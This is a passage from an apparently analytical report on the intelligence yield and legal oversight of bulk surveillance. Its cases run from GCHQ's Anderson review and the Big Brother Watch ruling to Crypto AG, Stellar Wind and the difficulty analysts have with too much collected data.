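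The 95 percent figure also leaves out attacks that banks, software companies and victims found themselves. If the agencies mainly look for attacks in intercepted traffic, it isn't surprising that they find nearly all of them that way.

Anderson's evidence shows that content was valuable too, which qualifies the committee's finding that metadata was the main source of value. Seven of the thirteen cases used metadata alone and six used content as well. None used content alone, because GCHQ almost always needed metadata to find the right message. But two-thirds of its highest-grade reports from intercepted material, those that might change government policy, keep an agent safe or fill in the details of a threat to someone's life, were based on content. So GCHQ mostly used metadata to work out whom to look at, and often needed content to produce important intelligence.

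### Three cases and their alternatives

After kidnappers took a group of hostages in Afghanistan, GCHQ searched bulk metadata and located the hostages within 72 hours. It then read the content of the kidnappers' communications, learned that the hostages were in immediate danger, and passed this on, and soldiers rescued them.

The team asked why GCHQ had not obtained a targeted warrant once it knew which phone or email address to watch. GCHQ replied that the location made this impractical, since a targeted warrant generally depends on a cooperative phone company. Requests to foreign companies often go through a foreign intelligence agency, which takes time, and some companies refuse. Anderson concluded that without bulk interception one or more hostages would very probably have died before anyone could attempt a rescue. Of the published cases, this is perhaps the clearest evidence that bulk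 interception achieved something other methods would not have, because time was short and the other methods were slow for reasons unrelated to GCHQ's preferences.

In another case, extremists used several methods of communication to hide what they were doing. GCHQ found a previously unknown email address, and through it a person. The civil liberties group Liberty argued that ordinary "contact chaining" could have done this, but it had only the government's brief public description, which did not mention the several methods. In contact chaining, an analyst starts with a known suspect, looks at whom the suspect contacts, and repeats the process with those people. This follows one kind of communication at a time. If a suspect phones one person and emails another from an account nobody has linked to him, a chain that begins with his phone never reaches the email account. Anderson thought it very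 unlikely that GCHQ would have found the address without bulk interception.

The main cyber case involved sophisticated malware that financial institutions already knew was a threat. GCHQ used intercepted metadata to find it on a nationally important computer network, where existing defences had failed to stop it. Commercial security companies could also have detected it in principle, but they protect only paying customers. Liberty argued that Britain would do better to rely on strong encryption, industry standards and better-defended networks. Anderson replied that all of these had a role but none had prevented this attack. That is a good answer for one attack, but it leaves open whether spending the same money on defences would have prevented more attacks, a comparison he deliberately did not make.

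Other cases were less clear-cut. GCHQ used bulk interception to identify a man who was sexually exploiting children online and carefully hiding his identity. It accepted that requests to phone and internet companies could have produced some of the same results, but Anderson agreed with GCHQ that such requests tend to give less complete information, especially about someone who takes these precautions. After attacks in France, GCHQ used metadata and content to help sort through about 1,600 leads and decide which mattered. The benefit was speed, because asking companies in many countries about 1,600 people would have taken far too long while further attacks were possible.

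The cases that Anderson was able to publish all concern terrorism, crime, hacking or military operations. None concerns diplomacy, although GCHQ listed its geopolitical teams among the users of bulk powers, and leaked documents describe its spying on delegates to the 2009 G20 meetings.

### The verdict and its critics

Anderson found that bulk interception was of "vital utility" across GCHQ's work. He accepted that alternatives would be enough in some cases, but thought that no alternative or combination of them could replace it, because they were often slower, riskier, more expensive or more intrusive. He also expected bulk interception to lose value gradually outside cyber-defence as encryption spread.

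Liberty (2016) complained that the review had failed to test whether the powers were necessary. This seems unfair as a criticism of how the team handled individual cases, where it repeatedly asked whether something less intrusive would have worked, but fairer as a criticism of the overall conclusion. Anderson didn't ask whether GCHQ could achieve most of the same results by tapping fewer bearers or keeping less of the traffic, and his terms of reference left the question of proportionality to Parliament.

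Liberty also objected to the team. Security clearance took about six months, and Anderson had roughly three for the whole review, so he could choose only people who were already cleared. That narrowed the field to people with recent ties to the state. Nowill, for instance, had helped run the technical side of GCHQ, whose work he was now reviewing. Anderson argued that nobody without such knowledge could have challenged GCHQ's engineers on technical points, and Nowill had left the agency eleven years earlier. A reviewer from a university might have been more sceptical but would have been easier to mislead.

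William Binney, a former technical director at the NSA, sent Anderson a more pessimistic view of bulk collection. Anderson preferred the opinion of other former intelligence staff whose experience was more recent and more closely tied to Britain. Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Yahoo told him that governments should watch specific, known users and should not collect internet communications in bulk, but they didn't dispute that bulk collection could be useful.

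The agencies had made little attempt to measure how often bulk interception succeeded. Managers told Anderson's team that analysts keep searching until they find an answer, and that success almost never comes from one power alone. Anderson had the impression that they thought the value of bulk interception was too obvious to need checking. This is a serious gap, because an agency that records only successful searches can't tell whether tapping half as many bearers would have been enough. The agencies also had good reason to measure this, because analysts could not read everything they collected, even on known targets.

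Some opponents of bulk interception would reject it even if it worked. At a hearing in October 2014, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee asked campaigners whether they would still object if it had demonstrably led to arrests or stopped terrorists. Isabella Sankey of Liberty said yes, and so did the others who answered. "That is the price you pay to live in a free society," she said. The committee replied that most of the British public would disagree. Like the critics of the SWIFT program, the campaigners hold that the intrusion happens when a government copies the data. European human rights law partly supports them, because it treats collection and storage as an interference with privacy that the state has to justify.

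The results of bulk interception are therefore relevant to whether it is lawful, but they do not settle the question. A power can save lives and still be unlawful if the rules governing it are too weak, which is roughly what the European Court of Human Rights went on to decide.

### What the law now requires

The committee's main recommendation in 2015 was to replace a complicated set of older laws with a single new one. The UK Government's *Government Response to the ISC Report on Privacy and Security* (2015) followed in December, after ministers had published a draft bill, and Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers Act in 2016. The Act kept bulk interception but changed who controls it.

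Under the old law a minister alone approved bulk warrants. Now a judge, called a judicial commissioner, must approve them too. Both must consider the warrant necessary for national security, though it can also serve other purposes, such as fighting serious crime. They must also consider whether less intrusive means would do. The warrant lists the purposes for which analysts may examine the material. To examine the content of communications of someone known to be in Britain, analysts need a further targeted warrant. An Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who replaced several older watchdogs, audits the system.

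The auditors can find mistakes. The previous commissioner recorded 57 interception errors in 2013 and 60 in 2014, counting targeted and bulk interception together. Most were technical or human mistakes, such as collecting too much or entering the wrong address. In 2014 one person deliberately ran unauthorised searches of metadata and lost their job and clearance. Like the NSA's compliance rate, these figures don't measure how useful the interception was.

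Campaign groups that had sued after Snowden's disclosures took their case to the European Court of Human Rights, whose Grand Chamber ruled on 25 May 2021. The judges found unanimously that Britain's old system of bulk interception violated the right to privacy, as did the way the government obtained metadata from communications companies (European Court of Human Rights press release, *UK surveillance regime*, 2021). By 12 votes to 5, they found no violation in the rules for requesting intercepted material from foreign governments, the part of the case closest to GCHQ's partnership with the NSA. The old system had also failed to protect journalists' confidential sources, as Voorhoof (2021) explains in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*.

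The court did not forbid bulk interception. Under its approach, as Milford (2021) summarises it, a state has wide freedom to decide that it needs such a system but much less over the safeguards, which the court now tests against eight criteria. The judges reasoned that bulk interception intrudes more at each stage, from the first copy to the moment an analyst reads a message, so it needs safeguards throughout. In the judgment, *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (European Court of Human Rights), they identified "fundamental deficiencies" in the old system, including that nobody independent of the government approved the warrants and that warrant applications did not include the categories of selector that analysts would use.

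The European Court of Human Rights found that the British bulk interception system Snowden exposed was unlawful, and Big Brother Watch's *UK mass surveillance found unlawful by Europe's highest human rights court* (2021) presents the ruling as definitive. But the full court also said that bulk interception can be lawful, as governments had wanted. Some academic critics were disappointed. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) criticised the court for no longer treating officials' access to stored data as a separate interference with privacy.

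The ruling had less practical effect in Britain than the headlines suggested, because the court was judging a law that Parliament had already replaced. The 2016 Act added the independent approval that the old system lacked. It is less clear that the Act dealt with the selectors, since a warrant might list a purpose such as "preventing terrorism" without the judge learning whether analysts will search for phone numbers, names or patterns of behaviour.

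In January 2023, the government appointed Anderson, by then Lord Anderson, to review the Act. According to *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, his remit covered large datasets about people, records of internet connections, some of the Act's definitions, and how well the warrant and oversight systems coped under pressure. Parliament's 2024 amendments mainly covered those subjects and the notices the government can serve on technology companies. Neither the remit nor the amendments reopened the question of whether tapping cables produces enough intelligence to justify it, so the public evidence on that still comes largely from the cases and files Anderson's team examined in the summer of 2016.

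## Did access to hubs give governments leverage as well as information?

Governments have used interception to learn what other governments privately think, and officials have said this helped them negotiate. But in the best-documented cases, the published records don't show a government changing its position because an opponent had read its messages.

In the cases below, a gain is *shown* if records link the intelligence to a change in what the other party did. It is *claimed* if someone who used or supplied the intelligence says it helped, and *inferred* if the public knows only that a government had access and a reason to use it. Several of these cases relied on hacking or tapping one person's phone rather than on a hub. They are still relevant because, if reading another government's messages rarely changes what it does, reading more of them at a hub may not either.

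### Reading the other side during negotiations

In 2010 the United States wanted the UN Security Council to impose further sanctions on Iran over its nuclear program. That spring, eleven NSA branches worked together to tell the American mission to the UN how other members would vote, according to NSA's *Silent Success* (2010), a top-secret internal article. The agency had been collecting the communications of countries including France, Japan, Mexico and Brazil since the negotiations began. On 9 June the Council adopted the sanctions by twelve votes to two, with Brazil and Turkey voting against and Lebanon abstaining.

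The American mission told the NSA that the intelligence had revealed when other ambassadors were telling the truth and where their "red lines" were, and had given it "an upper hand in negotiations". The negotiators were in a good position to judge, but they were thanking the agency that had supplied the intelligence, and the NSA printed their thanks in an article about its own success. The article doesn't name a country that changed its vote or a clause in the text that changed.

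The intelligence probably didn't decide the vote. A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. On 18 May, three weeks earlier, Rice had told reporters that the five permanent members and Germany had agreed on the draft (*Remarks by Ambassador Susan E. Rice*, 2010). A veto was therefore unlikely, and Washington needed only four of the ten elected members. It got seven, so even if intelligence had won over three of them, the resolution would have passed without their votes. Intelligence about Brazil's position evidently didn't change its vote.

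If the intelligence mattered, it was more likely during the earlier bargaining over the text, when the United States could have used it to judge how strong a draft France would accept. It may also have helped the United States win a larger majority, which gives sanctions more authority. The intelligence is claimed to have given the United States the upper hand, but any effect on the result is inferred.

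Britain spied on delegates to two G20 meetings in London in 2009, according to leaked documents first reported by the *Guardian*. The Independent's *British spies at GCHQ 'spied on foreign politicians at G20 summit meetings* reports that GCHQ and MI6 set up internet cafes that recorded what delegates typed, and that GCHQ got into delegates' BlackBerry phones. The targets included Turkey's finance minister and possibly 15 of his colleagues. The Irish Times' *Britain spied on foreign delegations at G20 summits in 2009, paper reports* explains that the cafes also captured login details, which let the agencies keep reading delegates' accounts after the delegates had gone home.

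In a January 2009 briefing paper, GCHQ planned to get intelligence relevant to the government's "desired outcomes" to the right people in time for them to use it. During the meetings, 45 analysts received a live summary of who was phoning whom. If Britain had proposed a new rule for banks and the Turkish delegation had immediately rung Ankara, the British minister could have guessed that the proposal had caused trouble without hearing the call.

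In an internal review a week after the September meeting, GCHQ called the phone-records pilot "very successful" and said it had been useful to see which delegations were active. This shows that the system worked and its users liked it, but neither newspaper account mentions a concession that Britain won with it, so any diplomatic gain is inferred.

### Access without a known result

Snowden's documents also revealed that the NSA had tapped German Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. The agency might have learned how far she would compromise on trade or on a European loan. But there is no public evidence that the US government used what it heard to win a concession from Germany, so this gain is also inferred.

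The political damage is easier to document. Merkel said that spying among friends "simply isn't done", and the German parliament opened an inquiry in March 2014. The inquiry also embarrassed Germany. Dobson writes in *Operation Rubicon* (2020) that parliament gradually discovered that the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, was more involved in global surveillance than many people had suspected.

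The case closest to the hubs in this report concerns payments. In 2013 *Der Spiegel* reported, again citing Snowden's documents, that an NSA branch called "Follow the Money" was collecting card and bank transactions outside the Treasury's program. Its database, Tracfin, held 180 million records in 2011, 85 percent of them card transactions, according to Finextra's *NSA snooped on Visa/Swift networks*. TechCentral.ie's *NSA monitored global financial transactions* gives about 84 percent, so at most about 29 million records could have come from SWIFT. emptywheel's *Double Dipping at SWIFT* relays that the documents named SWIFT as a "target" and that the NSA's hacking unit was involved.

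The Treasury program was limited to terrorism, but secret access would have let the NSA look at payments for other reasons, such as finding out who was paying a foreign minister. That could be a source of leverage, though there is no public example of the NSA using these records to pressure anyone. The leaked documents are evidence that the NSA collected the records, and any leverage is inferred from that.

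### Crypto AG, the longest-running case

Crypto AG was a Swiss company whose machines encrypted diplomatic and military messages for governments around the world. In 1951 its founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed with the American codebreaker William Friedman to sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND secretly bought the company, and some of the officials involved have since talked about the operation. The BND later sold its share, and the CIA stayed until 2018, according to *Operation Rubicon* by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring.

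So many governments relied on Crypto AG's machines that whoever controlled the designs had a reach similar to SWIFT's, even though customers' messages didn't pass through the company as they do through SWIFT. More than 120 countries bought the machines, according to Dover and Aldrich in *Cryptography and the Global South*, while Dobson and colleagues say more than sixty did.

The machines produced weaker ciphers than their buyers expected, sometimes by using shorter keys. They had no hidden channel that gave away the keys, so an agency still had to intercept each message and break the cipher. But it knew how the machine worked and had computers fast enough to try vast numbers of keys. By the early 1980s Crypto machines supplied more than half of the intelligence gathered by the NSA group that covered most of the world outside the Soviet Union and Asia.

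The hubs therefore yielded a very large amount of intelligence. It is harder to establish whether they also gave governments leverage, because policymakers rarely write down which intercept led them to a decision. Dover and Aldrich describe four episodes that officials considered especially striking.

Intercepted messages informed American officials during two negotiations. At the Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel in September 1978, they read Egypt's messages to its Arab allies in real time, so President Jimmy Carter could judge where he could get concessions. After Iranian students took 52 Americans hostage in November 1979, the United States could read the messages of both Iran and Algeria, the mediator. Bobby Ray Inman, then the NSA's director, said the agency could answer Carter's questions about Iranian thinking about 85 percent of the time.

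The Camp David account is better evidence of leverage than the hostage case, since Carter took part in the talks and could use what he learned to press Egypt. The account is still unproven, because nobody has published an Egyptian concession alongside the message that led Carter to ask for it. In the hostage case, Swissinfo reports that the intercepts changed the course of the crisis, but Iran held the hostages for more than a year while Washington was reading its messages. The intercepts may have helped the Americans settle the final terms, but they didn't allow Carter to force an early release.

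The two agencies learned from intercepts how Argentina's military government treated its opponents in the late 1970s. Argentina and five other South American dictatorships used Crypto machines to coordinate Operation Condor, a campaign of repression that included throwing prisoners out of aircraft. Dobson notes that neither the United States nor Germany acted on what it knew. The reasons are still unclear, but American officials made little effort to restrain the government. In his last year as Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger told Argentina's foreign minister, "We want you to succeed."

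The fourth episode comes closest to demonstrating a gain. The United States invaded Panama in December 1989 (Dover and Aldrich give October) to arrest its ruler, Manuel Noriega, on drug and money-laundering charges. He hid in the Vatican's embassy. The NSA found him because the Vatican was using a Crypto machine to communicate with the embassy, and American troops surrounded the building until he surrendered. They might soon have found him without the intercept.

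These accounts come largely from a 96-page CIA history and a set of BND interviews compiled in reply to it. Both agencies were proud of the operation, which CIA officers considered the "intelligence coup of the century", according to DW. Because the Germans were correcting what they saw as American mistakes, the points on which the two sources agree are fairly reliable. Their agreement is better evidence for the facts of the operation than for its effects, because both agencies had reason to overstate how much presidents relied on them.

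### From knowing to compelling

In each case where intelligence might have changed what someone did, another institution had to act on it. The troops in Panama could arrest Noriega, and Carter could press the Egyptians at Camp David. The Treasury office that requests SWIFT data can itself freeze a suspect's assets. An agency that only reads messages has to find someone with this kind of power, get the information to them in time, and persuade them to use it. In the Condor case, the information reached people who could act in time, but it did not persuade them to do so.

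The need for secrecy makes it harder to use intelligence as leverage. A negotiator can use intercepted instructions without revealing them, by holding out for terms that the other side is already authorised to accept. But a government that wants to threaten or publicly shame another usually has to reveal some of what it knows, and the target may then change its codes.

Ronald Reagan took that risk in 1986, after a bomb exploded in a Berlin nightclub. Intercepted messages implicated Libya, and he cited them publicly to justify an airstrike on Tripoli. The CIA, the NSA, GCHQ and the BND feared that Crypto AG's customers would realise why Washington was so well informed. Few seem to have done so, since governments kept buying the machines, but an agency can't count on its targets missing such a clue.

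This may be one reason why the public record contains so little evidence of leverage. Successful uses would go unnoticed, such as when a diplomat refused to compromise at the right moment, so the lack of documentation doesn't show that leverage was rare. But we can't assume it was common either, since agencies have every reason to tell their governments about successes, and we would expect leaked internal articles like the NSA's to mention specific ones.

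### Other people can use the same access

Any country that understood the flaw in Crypto AG's machines and had good enough computers could read the messages, even if it had no part in designing the flaw. GCHQ did so, although Germany had vetoed its attempt to join the partnership. During the Falklands war of 1982, Britain also received intercepted Argentine messages. Dover and Aldrich list the Netherlands, France, Israel and even the Soviet Union among the countries that eventually benefited, directly or indirectly.

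According to Electrospaces (2020), which translated the summary of a Swiss parliamentary inquiry, Switzerland's foreign intelligence service learned in 1993 who owned the company and used this knowledge to decrypt foreign messages, but didn't tell the responsible minister. A member of the inquiry said the machines had helped Switzerland during a hostage crisis in Libya.

The partners' own access wasn't secure. BND sources say that after Germany left the partnership, the CIA changed the machines' designs so that German analysts could no longer read the messages, despite a promise to keep sharing the results. The CIA's records show that it kept the agreement. Either way, whoever controlled the designs could shut out a former partner.

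Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials link to China, is a more recent example of one government benefiting from another's access. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, announced that Chinese hackers had broken into several American telecommunications companies. The hackers stole call records, along with the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders.

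That last item could be especially valuable to a foreign spy service because it could reveal which of its agents the FBI was watching. The court-ordered requests are separate from Section 702, and the two agencies did not say that the hackers got in through the companies' wiretap systems. But a company that collects communications for the government has to store them, or a record of the request, and an intruder can look for that data.

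### What exposure cost

After the program became public, the first thing the United States lost was access to some SWIFT messages, and the Treasury had to accept European conditions to regain it.

The most lasting dispute has been over ordinary business data. American companies need a legal basis for moving Europeans' personal information to the United States, and the EU's highest court has struck down two agreements that provided one, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020. It did so because American surveillance did not meet EU standards for privacy and for giving people a way to complain, as WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) explains.

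The third agreement, the Data Privacy Framework, took effect in July 2023, after the United States promised new limits on surveillance and set up a court to review Europeans' complaints. Europe, whose citizens were being watched, had used access to its data to get the United States to change its rules. This is a clearer case of leverage than most of the spying cases, and the leverage came from the threat of cutting off data rather than from secret knowledge.

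The new agreement is still in force but not secure. Philippe Latombe, a French politician, challenged it and lost in a lower EU court on 3 September 2025. He appealed on 31 October, asking the Court of Justice to annul the Commission's decision that the United States protects personal data adequately, according to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) called the agreement politically fragile. Microsoft has since obtained permission to support the Commission in the case, according to *Microsoft Joins Fight To Preserve EU-US Data Transfer Pact* (Grande, 2026).

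The lower court considered only whether protection was adequate when the European Commission made its decision in 2023, according to Mondaq's *Adekvansbeslutet för dataöverföringar mellan EU och USA utmanas*. Its ruling therefore doesn't settle what happens if American safeguards weaken later. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces companies' promises under the agreement. The Austrian privacy group noyb argues that the FTC is no longer independent enough for EU law. It has asked the European Commission to withdraw the agreement and plans to sue.

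EU and US officials said in November 2026 that the ruling didn't threaten the agreement (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). They run the agreement, so we would expect them to defend it. The dispute is also now less directly about the NSA, since the Federal Trade Commission polices companies rather than intelligence agencies. But because of the earlier rulings on surveillance, any weakness in American oversight now puts the whole agreement at risk.

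Exposure also drove customers away from Crypto AG. In March 1992 Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, who didn't know that the machines were rigged, and held him for nine months. The BND secretly supplied the $1 million that Iran demanded for his release. Bühler then told journalists about his suspicions. By 1996 countries including Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia had cancelled or suspended their contracts.

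These harms fell mostly on people who did not receive the intelligence. Bühler was imprisoned for nine months and then lost his job. American companies with no surveillance program of their own had to find another legal basis for moving data after each court ruling. An intelligence agency that doesn't suffer such harms will tend to overvalue access, even if it reports honestly what it learned.

### Is hub power overstated?

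Farrell and Newman's theory is most open to challenge on whether watching a hub lets a government change what others do. Drezner requires a bargaining advantage, and there is little public evidence that their panopticon effect provides one. Gains have been claimed for the UN vote and Camp David, but are only inferred in the G20 and Merkel cases. The chokepoint effect has stronger evidence in the exclusion of Iran's banks from SWIFT.

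In the 1960s, NSA leaders saw little need to buy Crypto AG, because they thought most of its customers were too unsophisticated to protect their messages anyway. If they were right, the agencies would have gained some of what the CIA later credited to owning the company even without buying it. The CIA thought that customers would improve, and events seem to have supported that view, since the agencies were still reading large amounts of traffic in the 1980s. However, nobody can say how much they would have read if Hagelin had sold to someone else.

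Keohane and Nye's view that newcomers fill the gaps in a network fits the 1990s fairly well. Better encryption became widely available, and by 1996 more governments in the Global South were writing their own ciphers. But the change was slow. Journalists and historians had published parts of the Crypto AG story since 1977, and Reagan's speech about Libya gave customers another warning. Most stayed with the company, partly because replacing the machines was expensive and an alternative might have been no safer.

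Some customers may also have had a reason to tolerate surveillance. Argentina's engineers repeatedly complained that the ciphers were weak, and Dover and Aldrich think its government probably suspected that the Americans were reading its messages. The government was more worried about Chile. That calculation changed in 1982, when its messages reached Britain during the Falklands War, but Argentina was still a Crypto customer in the 1990s.

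Europe has behaved similarly. Its courts have twice found that American surveillance violates Europeans' rights, and each time the Commission has negotiated a new agreement that keeps the data moving, because European businesses depend on American services. This supports Farrell and Newman's argument that hubs are hard to leave. A government can therefore keep collecting intelligence at a hub for years after the collection becomes public, as the United States has with SWIFT.

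## What kept the yield below the volume collected?

Almost nothing that crosses a hub is relevant to an investigation, and the agencies never had enough people to read even the part that was. Weak leads, legal restrictions and the targets' own precautions reduced the yield further. Hiring more analysts would have eased only some of these limits.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose an agency holds records on 100 million people, 1,000 of whom are terrorists. Its computer test flags 99 percent of the terrorists and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. The test finds 990 of the terrorists, but it also flags 99,999 people who are not terrorists. Only 990 of the 100,989 flags are right, or about 1 in 100.

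No agency is likely to have a test this accurate. Catching the ten terrorists it misses would hardly help, because the problem is false alarms. For half of its flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 100,000.

If the agency ran a second, equally accurate test on the people it had flagged, and that test's errors were independent of the first's, the list would shrink to 980 terrorists and 100 innocent people, which is very usable. But the second test needs new information. If the first test flagged a woman because she shares a phone with a suspect, rechecking the phone's records will flag her again. Somebody has to find out who uses the phone. At one working day per flag, checking everyone on the first list would keep about 460 people busy for a year.

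The FBI had a similar problem with tips in general. Johnson reported in *IG Says FBI Terrorism Tracking System Better, But Still Needs To Improve* that the bureau's main tracking system logged 108,000 possible threats and suspicious events from July 2004 to November 2007, and that the great majority led nowhere. Agents opened 600 criminal investigations from these entries, or one for every 180.

### What the FBI got from Stellar Wind

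On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised Stellar Wind, an NSA program that collected the content of some calls and emails, along with vast amounts of phone and email metadata. When someone in the United States appeared to have been in contact with a suspected terrorist abroad, the NSA sent that person's phone number or email address to the FBI as a tip.

The Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement* (2009), a top-secret report that the government later released with deletions, gives the best account of what happened next. FBI headquarters passed most of the tips to field offices. In Detroit and Seattle, the two offices the inspector general's staff visited, about half came with an order to investigate. An agent would look up the phone number in several databases, learn the subscriber's name and often interview the person.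 None of the agents the staff spoke to could recall opening an investigation after checking a number this way.

In January 2006 about 30 FBI analysts spent a week tracing the outcomes of a random sample of tips from 2001 to 2005. (These dates come from the inspector general, who had the FBI's study. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette gives 2001–04.) The analysts found that 1.2 percent of the tips were "significant", meaning they led the bureau to identify a terrorist, deport a suspected one or recruit an informant who could report on terrorists. The bureau also surveyed every email tip from August 2004 to January 2006 and found none significant, though many of those investigations were still open.

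The true share could be somewhat higher or lower than 1.2 percent. Headquarters had filtered out 28 percent of the sampled tips, and field offices had reported no result for another 22 percent. The analysts counted both groups as not significant. If the tips with no reported result had been significant as often as those with one, the share would rise to about 1.7 percent. The study also generally left out tips that field offices were free to ignore, some of which helped existing cases. But several of the "significant" tips concerned people the FBI was already investigating, and in at least one case the field office already had the information.

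Interviews in Seattle showed why a suspicious phone number could lead to the wrong person. The foreign callers, often relatives of the people they called, had no phone at home and used a prepaid service in a local shop. A terrorist may well have used the same number. The NSA could be right about the number and still have a worthless lead, because metadata identifies a phone, not the person using it.

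Field supervisors complained that the tips lacked basic details, such as the number and length of the calls. One said headquarters had turned the field offices into "insurance carriers" that had to investigate every number because nobody wanted to be responsible for ignoring the one that mattered.

The program's defenders did not think it should be judged by percentages. Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, said he "would not dismiss the potency of a program based on the percentage of hits". This is reasonable if one hit can prevent a massacre, but then the defence depends on the quality of the hits, and FBI staff struggled to describe good ones. The unit that handled the tips said the tips had helped identify unknown suspects, but it could not name a case.

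Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA when Stellar Wind began, argued that the FBI had mistaken "narrow threads" for certainties. He also thought the program had helped show that terrorists were less embedded in the United States than officials had feared. But a search that finds nothing is evidence that terrorists are absent only if it would probably have found them, and nobody knew how many Stellar Wind would have caught.

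The inspector general concluded that the information generally played a "limited role" in the FBI's counterterrorism work but had value in some cases.

### Two programs for phone records

The government later moved Stellar Wind's phone metadata collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, with orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Officials combined this program with Section 702 in the claim about 54 plots. The NSA received the call records of most Americans, without the content of the calls, and kept them for five years.

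The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) was much harsher than the board's verdict on Section 702 a few months later. The board found no case in which the phone records had "made a concrete difference" to the outcome of an investigation of a terrorist threat. Its members had received classified briefings and seen the system demonstrated at the NSA. They also let the intelligence agencies, which had every reason to produce a counterexample, check the facts in the board's draft analysis of the program's effectiveness.

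But *Statement of Board Members Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze*, by two later members, reports that the board split three to two on key findings about the program's value. One of the dissenters, Elisebeth Collins Cook, said she disagreed with the majority's analysis of the program's effectiveness, according to Rappler.

Congress replaced the program in 2015 with a narrower one under the USA Freedom Act. The phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order for each starting number. It could then collect the call records of that number and of every number in contact with it. Analysts call this two-hop collection because the records list numbers up to two steps from the start.

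It still produced 434 million records (some of them duplicates) on more than 19 million phone numbers in a single year, from 14 orders, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That is about 1.4 million numbers per order. A suspect in contact with 1,200 numbers, each in contact with 1,200 others, would account for that many. Some of those numbers could easily belong to shops, banks or call centres, which would link the suspect to thousands of strangers.

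The program cost over $100 million over three years, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board described it as dormant when it reviewed the results. The NSA repeatedly struggled to keep the data accurate and follow the rules, and the errors came back after it tried to fix them. Collecting fewer records did not solve the problem because the companies had created the records for their own business rather than for intelligence work.

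### More messages than readers

By early 2004 the NSA had 85 billion phone and online records but was badly short of linguists, according to internal articles that The Intercept (2016) published. The FBI had the same shortage. The Washington Times (2004) reported that the bureau had failed to translate nearly 500,000 hours of recordings from terrorism and espionage cases since the September 2001 attacks.

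NSA staff worried for years that the agency was collecting more than it could use. In documents published by The Intercept (2015), an analyst compares the agency to two men who buy melons for a dollar, sell them for a dollar and conclude that they need a bigger truck. The same analyst had tried and failed to find out which collection of phone metadata mattered most, in case the agency ran out of storage. Colleagues joked that the only way to learn whether a source was important was to shut it off and see if anyone screamed. In its 2013 budget request, the intelligence community asked for $48.6 million for "Coping with Information Overload".

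A GCHQ slide in the same collection explains why extra leads can make an analyst less productive. An analyst given three leads, one of them interesting, may have time to follow it up, but will probably not get much use from three hundred leads, ten of them interesting. For example, an analyst with time for three leads a day would find the interesting one among three, but three picked at random from the three hundred would include an interesting one only about one day in ten.

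British agencies struggled to review even the communications of people they had chosen to watch. The PRESTON program, which a GCHQ unit helped to run, intercepted the communications of targets named in warrants signed by a minister. In one six-month period it collected more than 5 million calls, messages and other items, and 97 percent went unviewed, according to a 2009 study published by The Intercept (2016). Someone therefore viewed more than 150,000 items, or over 800 a day. Many of the rest may have been junk, but nobody could be sure without looking. The backlog can't be explained by targets being rare among the people monitored, because the program collected only from people a minister had agreed to target.

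In February 2010 British officials warned that MI5, the domestic security service, could collect "significantly more than it is able to exploit fully", and might fail to find life-saving intelligence it already had. They were preparing a briefing for the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, so they may have had a reason to stress MI5's lack of resources. But officials repeated the concern in another internal report that March, blaming a lack of staff and tools, and the PRESTON study had found a similar backlog.

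### Attackers the agencies already knew

Three years later, two men murdered a British soldier, Lee Rigby, on a London street. MI5 knew both men well. An investigation found that the agency had missed warning signs, including records of one man's phone calls to an al-Qaeda-linked radical in Yemen. The same man had also discussed his intention to murder a soldier in an online message. The Intercept suggests that overload may have contributed, which is plausible for the phone records. Overload could explain missing the message only if MI5 already had it.

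Snowden argued that the attackers in France, Canada and Australia were under surveillance, and that the agencies failed to single them out because they were watching too many people. More collection would not have helped the police learn these men's names, but knowing who a man is doesn't reveal his plans. Suppose a service has 3,000 people on its books and three of them will attack this year. Even a test that wrongly flagged only 5 percent of the others would produce about 150 false alarms, and following 150 people around the clock takes a great many officers. Attacks by known people therefore show a shortage of attention rather than carelessness.

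Agencies can also fail to use information they didn't collect in bulk. On 10 July 2001, Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, wrote a memo warning that potential terrorists might be training in aviation in the United States. The bureau already had this warning and didn't need to search intercepted traffic to find it. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2004) examined allegations that the bureau had failed to act on such warnings before the September 11 attacks.

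### Starting from a known name

Most of the programs avoided the worst of the false alarms by starting from a person already of interest, as the Treasury's searches and Section 702 collection do. The phone-records programs also needed a starting number. This approach produces better leads, but the agency depends on someone else, such as an informant or a foreign police force, to supply a name or number to start from.

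Suppose that in the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 terrorists are among the 1.4 million people within two steps of a known suspect. If the agency tests only those people, it flags 198 terrorists and about 1,400 others, so one flag in eight is correct instead of one in 100. But it never tests the other 800 terrorists, including any who have kept away from known extremists. They may be the people the police are least likely to find by other means.

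GCHQ tries to get around this by searching for combinations of criteria, and Anderson found cases in which the method worked. But the searches still need a starting point, such as a town, an email provider or a habit. They won't pick out someone who has done nothing distinctive online, however much of his traffic the agency has stored.

### Restrictions and precautions

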